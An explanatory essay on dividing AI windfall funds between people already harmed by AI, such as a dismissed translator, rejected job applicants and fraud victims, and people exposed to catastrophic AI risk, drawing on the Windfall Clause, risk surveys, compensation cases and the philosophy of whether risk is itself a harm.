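# Dividing AI windfall funds between people already harmed by AI and people exposed to catastrophic AI risk

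## What is the fund, and who has a claim on it?

A windfall fund is money set aside for the public out of AI profits or AI company shares. A company can create one by pledge, or a government can do so by taxing AI companies or, as in the AI wealth fund proposals of 2026, by owning part of them. Someone then has to decide who gets the money.

Two people might apply to the fund. One is a translator whose agency now uses an AI system and has let her go. She can say what she lost and when. The other is a bus driver with a steady job who has lost nothing to AI. Like nearly everyone else, he faces a chance that advanced AI will one day kill him or end human control over the future. AI companies create that risk without asking him and keep most of the profit if things go well. Both want payment from the same fund, the translator for her loss and the driver for the risk he faces.

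### The Windfall Clause

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, produced the first worked-out proposal for such a fund. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined a contract that an AI company would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning enormous profits, promising to give away part of any it later made. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) filled in the legal and financial detail in a full-length report with the same title. Signing is voluntary, but the contract binds a company that signs.

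The amount the company owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the output of the world economy. Using a share accounts for economic growth, since a profit that looks very large today might look modest in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues put the start of a "windfall" at roughly 1 percent of world output. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD forecasts world output of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

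| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | none | $0 |

The arithmetic is correct. One tenth of a percent of $268 trillion is $268 billion, and 1 percent is $2.68 trillion, which leaves $2.32 trillion of the company's $5 trillion profit above the windfall line. The company owes $488.12 billion in total, a little under 10 percent of its profit. About 95 percent of that comes from profit above the line, so a company whose profit falls just short of it owes very little. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the $5 trillion figure for ease of illustration and did not claim that it is likely.

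They were much less definite about who should receive the money. Both applicants can find support in the text, though the translator can find more. The 2019 version promises "particular attention towards mitigating any downsides" of the AI that earns the windfall, and the 2020 report proposes to compensate people who lose their work through no fault of their own, as a sort of "unemployability insurance". The driver's only support is a remark in the conclusion of both versions that a future in which a few companies collect the whole windfall would be undesirable, partly because humanity at large "will have borne the risk" of the innovations along the way.

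That remark gives the driver's claim only weak support. O'Keefe and colleagues do not specify which risk they mean. They list lost jobs, inequality, a disorderly transition and better norms among AI companies as public motives, but not catastrophe. They also offer the remark as a reason to share profits widely, which is weaker than saying the profits are owed. Still, the reason applies to people who have lost nothing, and the driver needs a reason of that kind.

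Their ideas for paying out the money are split in the same way, and they do not choose among their three sketches. One, the Windfall Trust, would make all living people equal beneficiaries, so the driver and the translator would receive the same amount. Elsewhere in the report, they object to spending the whole windfall on a universal basic income, partly because equal payments are poorly aimed at the particular harms AI causes. The other two sketches would pay neither applicant directly. One would fund the most cost-effective welfare projects in the world, and the other would fund uses of AI that serve the United Nations' development goals.

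### Losses, risks and kinds of claim

The translator has suffered a *realized harm*, a loss that has already happened to an identifiable person or group. In her case, the loss is her salary. The driver has a case of *pure exposure*, which means he has been put at risk of a harm that has not happened by the time of payment. A payment he receives in 2030 is for exposure even if a catastrophe happens in 2050. The groups overlap because the translator faces the same risk, so she has two possible claims and the driver has one.

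Claimants can be paid before or after harm occurs. *Ex post compensation* goes only to people who are actually harmed and is based on the size of their loss, so the fund would replace the $30,000 in income that the translator lost. *Ex ante compensation* goes to everyone at risk, whether or not harm follows. It is usually measured as the probability of the harm times the size of the loss, so a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 is worth $500 to each person who faces it. Under a Risk Compensation Principle, imposing a risk already creates a debt, which would make such payments a duty. Compensation for extinction risk can only be paid in advance, because nobody would be left to pay or collect it afterward.

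The legal argument for the Windfall Clause depends on the same contrast. Company directors owe a duty to their shareholders, and a $488 billion gift looks like a gross breach of it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, which is small because any given company is very unlikely to reach windfall profits. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

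Claims also differ in their grounds. Someone with a *corrective claim* demands that the party responsible for a loss or wrong make it good, as when a pensioner demands her savings back from the swindler who took them with a cloned voice. A *distributive claim* is a claim to a fair share of some good, based on need, equality or a similar ground. The same pensioner makes one if she asks a public fund for help because she is now poor, regardless of who caused her poverty. Either applicant to the windfall fund could make either kind of claim. The driver might make a corrective claim that AI companies wrong him by risking his life, or a distributive claim that everyone deserves an equal share of the proceeds of a technology this large.

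The corrective argument doesn't fit a pledged fund well, because a company pays in when it has earned a windfall, and that company may have had nothing to do with the translator's dismissal. Any corrective claim she has may be against somebody else.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the disagreement over estimates of the risk arises because these are different events. For example, people might survive a loss of control in good health.

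The most careful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked experts in May and June 2026 about the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. According to the panel's report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures are 0.08 percent and 1 percent. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Even with rapid progress, the driver's own chance of dying in such a catastrophe by 2100 could be nearer 1 percent than 10, because a catastrophe that only just met the definition would kill one person in ten.

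An older, better-known figure comes from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates. A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. The survey's organisers defend the 5 percent as robust in AI Impacts' *FAQ* because four wordings of the question produced similar medians, one of which was 10 percent.

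Estimates by individuals vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from effectively zero to 99.9 percent, the estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In that list, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10 to 20 percent, and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio gives 20. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent for a civilization-scale catastrophe, a figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also quotes. In September 2026 CBS News reported a similar estimate from a researcher at the same company in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). That month the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*,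 quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts the chance of losing control at 75 percent over a period of full-speed development.

Some of this spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. The length of the period matters a great deal, and many of the individual estimates have no end date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives about 11 percent over one year and about 45 percent over five, so two people who agree about the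 danger can give very different estimates if they have different periods in mind.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that this hides the uncertainty and variety of their opinions. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3 percent of those who answered named existential risk, while about 11 percent named malicious use and 7 percent named jobs. This does not contradict the 5 percent median, since a researcher can believe in a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud. Opinion may also have moved since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier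 development. In addition, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of AI outrunning human control.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied far less than those of human experts. But the models were trained on what humans have written about the subject, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself.

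The driver's ex ante compensation is proportional to the forecast probability, so a payment of $100 at 2 percent becomes $500 at 10 percent and $3,750 at 75 percent. The translator's lost salary is the same under every forecast.

### When the order of payment matters

Suppose the translator has a valid claim to $40,000 and the driver a valid claim to $10,000. A fund that holds $50,000 can pay both in full, so whose claim is stronger matters only if the fund holds less. If it holds $25,000 and pays the translator first, the driver gets nothing. If it pays the driver first, the translator gets $15,000. Under *pro rata payment*, in which every valid claim receives the same percentage of its value, the translator gets $20,000 and the driver gets $5,000.

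A windfall fund will probably have too little money at first, as the Windfall Clause shows. On the 2018 figures that O'Keefe and colleagues used, Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, and it would have owed nothing. Of all existing companies, only the oil producer Saudi Aramco had profits large enough to owe anything. They wanted early payments to be small so that companies would get used to paying and distributors would have time to set up while little was at stake. But even a company whose profits reached 1 percent of world output in their 2060 economy, or $2.68 trillion, would owe only $24.12 billion, about $2.40 each for ten billion people.

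AI can cause losses before it produces a windfall. A company can put translators out of work years before its profits approach 1 percent of world output. Even single categories of loss are already large compared with an early fund. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI reported for 2025. AI accounts for only part of the total, but the total covers only one kind of crime, reported to one country's police.

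Exposure claims could keep the fund short of money for much longer, because there are so many of them. If each person has a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a life is valued at a deliberately low $100,000, each claim is worth $1,000. Ten billion claims would total $10 trillion, twice the profit of the company in the example. Paying them first would use up more than twenty years of its $488 billion annual payments, and the translator would receive nothing in that time.

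## Which harms from AI already in use give rise to a claim?

Before a windfall fund compensates a translator, someone has to check that she suffered a loss, that AI caused it, and that someone else ought to make it good. Claims over job losses, biased or unlawful decisions, and fraud fail different checks.

### Lost jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divided the ranking into fifths, and compared employment in each fifth for workers of different ages.

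Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The more exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022. If they had kept pace with the other occupations, they would have 110, so the shortfall is 19 percent, up from 15 percent about a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

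Most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. This makes the translator an unusual case, at least among employees (the data leave out freelancers, and many translators are freelance). A more typical case is a 23-year-old graduate who finds fewer junior office jobs to apply for.

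Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell 18 percentage points further in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but they do not claim that AI caused the gap. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9 points, and also allowing for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The occupations had also begun to diverge around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Evidence for AI as a cause includes the fact that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

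Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hiring records from four English-speaking countries and found that the AI effect largely disappears once they separate out remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Nobody has yet explained why the two sets of data give different results.

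The French evidence looks much like the American. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more sharply since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. It also reported that fewer contracts were ending and that firms using AI intensively had not shrunk compared with others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the study's headline figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

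Canadian evidence is less favourable to the graduate. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada did find a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations. It attributed this to slower hiring and found little difference in how often people lost or left jobs.

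AI has probably kept some young people in some countries from getting a first job, but the number is uncertain. Even with a better estimate, a fund that pays individuals would still have to identify who lost out. Suppose 500 graduates apply for 100 junior posts and AI removes 19 of the posts. Then 419 graduates don't get a job, 19 of them because of AI. Nobody can say which 19 would have been hired, so no graduate can prove an individual loss, even though the group has lost 19 jobs.

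The translator can at least name the job she had, but she will find it hard to show why it ended. The French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, warns that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A fund that paid for AI job losses would make this worse, because a worker would gain by blaming AI and the employer would have no reason to contradict her.

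The translator is also more likely to qualify for existing help. A graduate with no work history usually can't get unemployment insurance or severance pay, which go to people who had a job.

### Is it a wrong to replace a worker with a better technology?

Even if the translator can prove that the agency dismissed her because an AI system translates more cheaply, the law would normally give her no damages. Judges settled the principle in 1410, when two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced their fees down from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost because the rival had harmed them without violating any of their rights. They had no right to keep their pupils, and the translator likewise has no right to the agency's business beyond what her contract gives her.

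A second reason is that if lost business gave rise to a claim, anyone with a stake in an old method could charge for permission to replace it with new technology. In 1837 the owners of a toll bridge in Boston asked the US Supreme Court for protection against a new bridge that would take their traffic. Chief Justice Taney refused, partly because granting it would have let the old turnpike companies bring the same complaint against the railways.

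Suppose the translator earned $30,000 a year and the AI system costs $2,000. If the agency had to go on paying her $30,000 after switching to AI, switching would cost more than keeping her, so it wouldn't switch. But much of what she loses is gained by the agency or its customers, who now pay less for the same translation, and a court that counted only her loss would ignore that gain.

She may have been wronged in some other way. If the agency broke her contract or didn't make a redundancy payment it owed her, she can sue for that. If an AI company copied her published translations without permission to train its system, she may have a copyright claim. That claim would be for the copying, so she would have it even if she had kept her job, and a translator who lost her job but whose work nobody copied would not.

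None of this shows that she should bear the whole loss. A smaller payment would leave most of the gain in place. If she finds other work at $20,000, the agency could make up the $10,000 difference and still be $18,000 a year better off than before. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement when the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nicholas Kaldor, who proposed the test in 1939, used the repeal of Britain's grain tariffs as his example and left it to politics whether the landlords who lost should be compensated. People who think losers should be compensated argue that it is unfair for a society to allow a change because it makes people better off overall, then leave a few of them to bear the losses. The philosopher Aaron James makes this kind of argument about international trade in *Fairness in Practice* (2012), which holds that countries that trade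 with each other must protect people from the harms trade does them.

The economist Steven Landsburg argued the opposite in 2008. He asked whether someone who has bought shampoo from the local pharmacist for years, and then finds it cheaper online, owes the pharmacist compensation. Hardly anyone thinks so. Landsburg also pointed out that people who lose from trade have gained from it all their lives through cheaper goods. Similarly, the translator has presumably bought many things that were cheaper because machines had replaced other workers.

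His example works well against a corrective claim, because the shopper did the pharmacist no wrong and so owes no damages. It is weaker against a scheme that spreads the cost across everyone who gains, because such a scheme doesn't depend on the shopper having done anything wrong. The argument from lifelong gains also depends on gains and losses evening out over a lifetime, and they may not for someone who loses her profession at 55.

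### The precedent of trade adjustment assistance

The United States built a scheme of this kind for workers who lost their jobs to imports. When President Kennedy proposed trade adjustment assistance in 1962, he told Congress that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". The programme offered retraining, and income support that continued after ordinary unemployment benefit ran out. Later, workers over 50 who had to take a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total. The translator would get $5,000 a year if she were over 50.

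Workers did not have to show that an importer had done anything wrong, and the federal government, not the importers, paid them, as one would expect of a distributive scheme. But they did have to show what caused their job loss, and this requirement nearly made the programme fail at the start. Under the 1962 law, officials had to find that imports resulting from a trade concession were the major factor, and no group of workers qualified until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, so that imports only had to have "contributed importantly", which the statute defines as an important cause that need not outweigh any other. A fund for AI job losses would also have to choose how strict a causal test to apply, but with worse evidence, because there is no equivalent of customs records for the tasks that offices hand to language models.

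Help of this sort can work. Some officials approved petitions more readily than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) used this to compare similar workers and found that those admitted to the programme earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than those who were not. The programme stopped admitting new groups in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

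This precedent supports the translator's claim but does little for the graduate's, because it covered people who had lost a job and not people who had never been hired. Critics also pointed out for decades that if two workers from the same town lose the same wage, one to imports and the other to a change in fashion, only the first gets extra help. That looks arbitrary if the ground for helping is need. This objection is weaker against a fund made of AI profits, since its money comes from the change that put the translator out of work, and under the fairness argument, those who gain from a change should help those who lose from it. But this reasoning limits what she can ask for. Losing work to AI normally gives rise to a distributive claim, so she has to compete with everyone else who has one, including people who are poorer than she is for reasons unconnected with AI.

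### Discriminatory and unlawful decisions

A person treated unlawfully by a computer system has a much better case for correction, because someone has wronged her under existing law. The most far-reaching American case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI recommendation system, which employers use to sort applications, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 have joined him and say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday with almost no success.

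In May 2025 the court let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which other people in the same position can choose to join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Rita Lin replied that if so, Workday's alleged discrimination was widespread, which was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release by their lawyers (Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, 2026). In February 2026 Workday was asking the court to dismiss the claims, and the two sides disputed whether the federal age law covers disparate impact, meaning a policy that unintentionally harms older people more. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents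 retired people, supported the applicants' position on disparate impact (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026).

The 2025 order was preliminary. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for this kind of certification is low. The court did not find that the software discriminated, and it awarded no money.

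The case has already changed who may be held responsible. Workday says it does not reject anyone and that employers make the decisions, while employers can say they relied on Workday. The court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent, partly to avoid a loophole in which neither would be held responsible. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, expects the ruling to expand the liability of companies that sell AI hiring tools.

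Tracing the decision to AI is fairly easy here in principle, since the software may keep a record of how it scored each applicant. Measuring the loss is harder. If 200 people applied for a job and the software unlawfully screened out a 52-year-old, she did not necessarily lose the salary, because the employer might have chosen someone else anyway. If her chance was one in 200 and the job would have paid her $50,000 more than she earned elsewhere, the lost chance is worth $250. The age-discrimination law provides for back pay, and for double that amount when an employer broke the law wilfully. To receive either, a claimant first has to connect the discrimination to lost pay, though she has suffered a wrong even if she can't.

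The two best-known cases in which people did receive money were both about government benefits, and neither was mainly a case about AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was simple automation that involved no learning or prediction. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the ones when she had no income. The system would then send her a debt notice and leave her to prove it wrong.

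The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It later cancelled the debts and refunded the money. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. After a royal commission exposed how much officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, bringing compensation on top of the refunds to A$587 million.

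Machine learning played a supporting part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a score. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. But it was a rule written and enforced by people that ruined families. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as a missing signature, had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Some parents came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, which did not involve the model, and faced the same demands.

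The Dutch state cancelled debts and paid each recognised victim at least €30,000, and parents who could show larger losses could ask for more. With roughly 40,000 recognised parents, the flat payments alone come to about €1.2 billion. Because the sum was flat, most families didn't have to prove their losses in detail, and nobody had to show whether the model or a member of staff had selected their file.

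A fund that paid only for harm caused by AI would exclude victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme, even though their losses and the government's wrongdoing are clear. It would also cover some parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal but not others, depending on how the tax authority first flagged them. In both countries, the body that made the decision could afford to compensate people and did so. When a solvent government is at fault, it is not obvious why compensation should come from AI profits instead.

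### Fraud

Official statistics have only recently begun to separate AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center did so in its report for 2025, in which about 22,000 complaints mentioned AI. Those complaints involved losses of about $893 million, or roughly $40,000 each, around 4 percent of the report's total of nearly $21 billion. Investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses.

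This figure depends on what victims told the FBI, so it could be too high or too low. Someone who sends money after hearing a cloned voice may still believe they spoke to a relative or a human impostor, while other fraud victims may blame AI for a scam that a person carried out without it. The total also leaves out everyone who never complained. Even so, it suggests that paying for AI fraud would not by itself exhaust a windfall fund. A company at the Windfall Clause's 1 percent line would owe $24 billion, which is 27 times the American figure.

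The pensioner can easily prove her loss with her bank statement. In some cases AI's role is also clear. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the colleagues he saw were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. That fraud would have been hard to run without AI. But criminals were defrauding grandparents by phone long before they could clone voices, so the pensioner might have lost her savings anyway. Whoever writes the payment rule would have to choose between paying all victims of frauds that used AI and paying only those who lost money because of AI, meaning the fraud would have failed without it.

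The pensioner has clearly been wronged, and she has a very strong corrective claim against the criminal who stole from her. But he is probably abroad and probably impossible to find, so she is unlikely to recover anything from him. The company that made the voice-cloning tool can be found and has money, but it did not steal from her. Courts are usually reluctant to hold a seller responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, particularly when the product has many lawful uses.

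The company's position is worse if it could easily have prevented the crime. In 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning a person's voice without consent. A company can ask the speaker to read out a sentence chosen for the occasion, which a thief with an old recording cannot do. Omitting such a cheap check when the misuse is so easy to foresee looks careless, and a victim could sue for negligence on that basis. She would still need to know which tool the thief used. If he ran a freely downloadable model on his own computer, no company may have any record of it.

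Motor insurance shows how victims can be compensated when the wrongdoer can't be found. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, and all motor insurers fund it through a levy, even though they didn't cause the crashes. The reasoning is that those involved in an activity that regularly produces victims should compensate them even when the driver at fault has disappeared. AI companies could fund a similar scheme for people harmed by cloned voices. A windfall fund would be a poor substitute, since its money may come years too late for these victims.

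In some places, banks are already another source of compensation. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's banks sharing the cost. The rules apply whether or not the criminal used AI. In the United States, a bank generally has to refund a transfer that a thief made from a customer's account, but not one that the customer was tricked into making. A pensioner in Leeds who is deceived by a cloned voice can therefore get her money back while one in Ohio gets nothing, which may matter when both apply to a fund.

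### Different kinds of claimant

A fund could pay only people who can prove a loss, trace it to AI and show that someone wronged them. It would then pay some fraud victims and some rejected applicants, who may be able to seek compensation from a bank or a defendant, but refuse the graduate, who has neither option. A fund that paid according to need might help the graduate, but it would have little reason to ask whether AI was to blame.

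| Claimant | Certainty of loss | Traceability to AI | Wrongfulness | Other routes to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator who lost her job | High, since she had a salary | Moderate; depends on the employer's account | Normally none | Unemployment insurance, severance pay |
| Graduate whom nobody hired | Low for any one person | Low for any one person; disputed for the group | Normally none | Few without a work history |
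| Applicant screened out by hiring software | A lost chance, often a small one | High if the scores survive | High if she proves discrimination | Lawsuit for back pay |
| Person with a false Robodebt debt | High, from government records | None; the system only did arithmetic | High | Refund and class action |
| Parent in the Dutch benefits scandal | High | Partial; a model picked some of the files | High | State payment of at least €30,000 |
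| Pensioner deceived by a cloned voice | High, from bank records | Varies; the call may leave no trace | High for the criminal, uncertain for the developer | Bank refund in Britain, often none in the US |

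## Is exposure to a catastrophic risk itself a harm?

The bus driver has lost no income and suffered no injury, so his claim on a windfall fund looks weaker than the translator's. His claim would look much stronger if exposure to a risk were itself a harm, because he would then have already been harmed, as would nearly everyone alive. Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether exposure to risk is a harm.

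*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen 2022) gives one of the simplest examples of a risk that causes no injury. While a woman is asleep, her housemate plays Russian roulette with her, pointing the gun at her and pulling the trigger. The gun has a one in six chance of firing, but it doesn't fire, and the housemate never does it again. Suppose the sleeper never finds out. Almost everyone would agree that the housemate did something seriously wrong, but the question is whether she also harmed the sleeper.

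Bowen uses a standard definition of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeper wakes in the same health and with the same day ahead of her, so only the risk could make her worse off. Philosophers call this a *pure risk*, meaning that the harm never happens and the person at risk doesn't know about the risk. For a driver who has read about AI and worries about it, the worry may be a harm even if the risk is not.

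The answer affects who can claim compensation. Rowe (2021) points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that many people think the victim of a wrong has a claim to compensation only if the wrong also harmed her. The philosopher David McCarthy rejects that condition and would make people liable for risks that harm nobody. But if risk is itself a harm, a driver who wrongly endangers someone could owe her compensation even if McCarthy's theory is mistaken.

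### Losing a chance

If someone burns your lottery ticket the night before the draw, you have lost something even if the ticket would not have won, because you could have sold it that night for what you paid. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) treats safety similarly, in that a chance of something good is a benefit and a chance of something bad is a harm, whatever happens afterwards. If someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger on a sleeping housemate, the sleeper's chance of surviving the night falls from nearly 100 percent to about 83 percent. On this view, that is a harm even if the gun doesn't fire.

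Finkelstein starts from a common definition of harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. She argues that everyone has a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing such a risk on someone harms them. The risk has to be a fact about the world, not just somebody's opinion. She measures it as a relative frequency, which is how often events of the same type end in harm.

The lottery ticket analogy makes the argument look more convincing than it is. The ticket's owner could have sold it, but the sleeper could not have sold her safety. Because she survived the night, she got the only thing she wanted her safety for.

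In 1995, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry had already raised a problem with treating risks as frequencies. A frequency describes a group, and each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 5 percent of men the driver's age have a heart attack within ten years, as do 12 percent of smokers his age and 4 percent of smokers his age who exercise every day. If he belongs to all three groups, he has three different risks. Choosing a different group changes his risk without changing anything about him, so Perry concludes that a risk of this kind is not a loss in itself. He also argues that facts alone can't settle how large a risk one person has imposed on another, because someone has to judge what the person imposing it ought to have known, and that judgement is partly moral.

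The English case *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987) shows the practical difference. A hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury from a fall. The trial judge found that prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding permanent disability and awarded him a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award because the fall had probably already destroyed too many blood vessels for treatment to work. On this view, if prompt treatment would save 25 of every 100 such patients, the delay harms only those 25, and the lost chance is not itself a harm.

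Perry's argument works well for the boy because the fall had already settled whether treatment could save his hip. It is less convincing if the outcome is still open, as it seems to be for AI development, which depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made. But AI creates a worse problem for Finkelstein's measure. There is no group of planets that have built advanced AI, so nobody can count how many suffered a catastrophe, and the driver's risk has no size if risk has to be a relative frequency.

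Rowe's objection concerns when the harm is supposed to happen. In his example, a machine tumbles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at a man on a park bench if ball 13 comes out. The man notices nothing, and another ball comes out. The machine did not harm him before it was switched on, because there was no risk yet, or at the moment of the draw, because by then he was safe. That leaves the seconds when the balls were tumbling. Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows every cause and can see that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian who knew of the prediction and cared only about the man's interests would pay nothing to stop the machine, yet it would be worth paying something to remove a real harm.

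In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), Stefánsson replies that this example contains no risk. He defines an objective probability as the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have if she knew everything that can be known about the relevant facts. If a perfect predictor can be certain that ball 13 won't come out, the probability was zero and the man was never in danger. If nobody could be certain, the danger was real and the guardian would have a reason to pay. Stefánsson compares risk to temperature, which can make it unsafe to go running even if the runner has no thermometer.

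This is a good answer to Rowe, and it also avoids the problem of the missing planets, because an ideal reasoner doesn't need a large sample. But a fund could not use it to work out what anyone had lost, because expert forecasters know far less than an ideal reasoner would. The ideal reasoner's figure might be 40 percent, or so close to zero that the driver has lost almost nothing. A fund that paid him based on a forecast could not find out the true figure. Rowe similarly points out that people who impose risks usually can't tell how large the objective risk is.

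### Wanting to be safe

Finkelstein has another argument that relies less on what a chance is. Most people want not to be at risk. If people's lives go worse when they don't get what they want, then being at risk makes most people's lives go worse, even if they never learn of the risk.

Critics ask which wants count. If they are the wants people actually have, the theory gives odd results, since a man with an undiscovered cherry allergy may want a slice of cherry pie. If they are the wants people would have with full information, the risk seems to disappear, because a fully informed sleeper would know that the gun was not going to fire and would have nothing to object to. Bowen rejects the idea that risk is a harm but thinks it survives this objection, because we can ask what the sleeper would want if she knew everything about the gun except how the game would end, and she would want her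 housemate to put it down.

His own objection is that people want safety only as a means to something else. Suppose Dan hopes for snow so that he can go skiing, but when it snows, he never goes. The snow did him no good, because he wanted it only for the skiing. Similarly, the sleeper wants not to be at risk of a bullet only because she wants not to be shot. Since nobody shot her, she got what she really wanted, and being at risk did her no harm.

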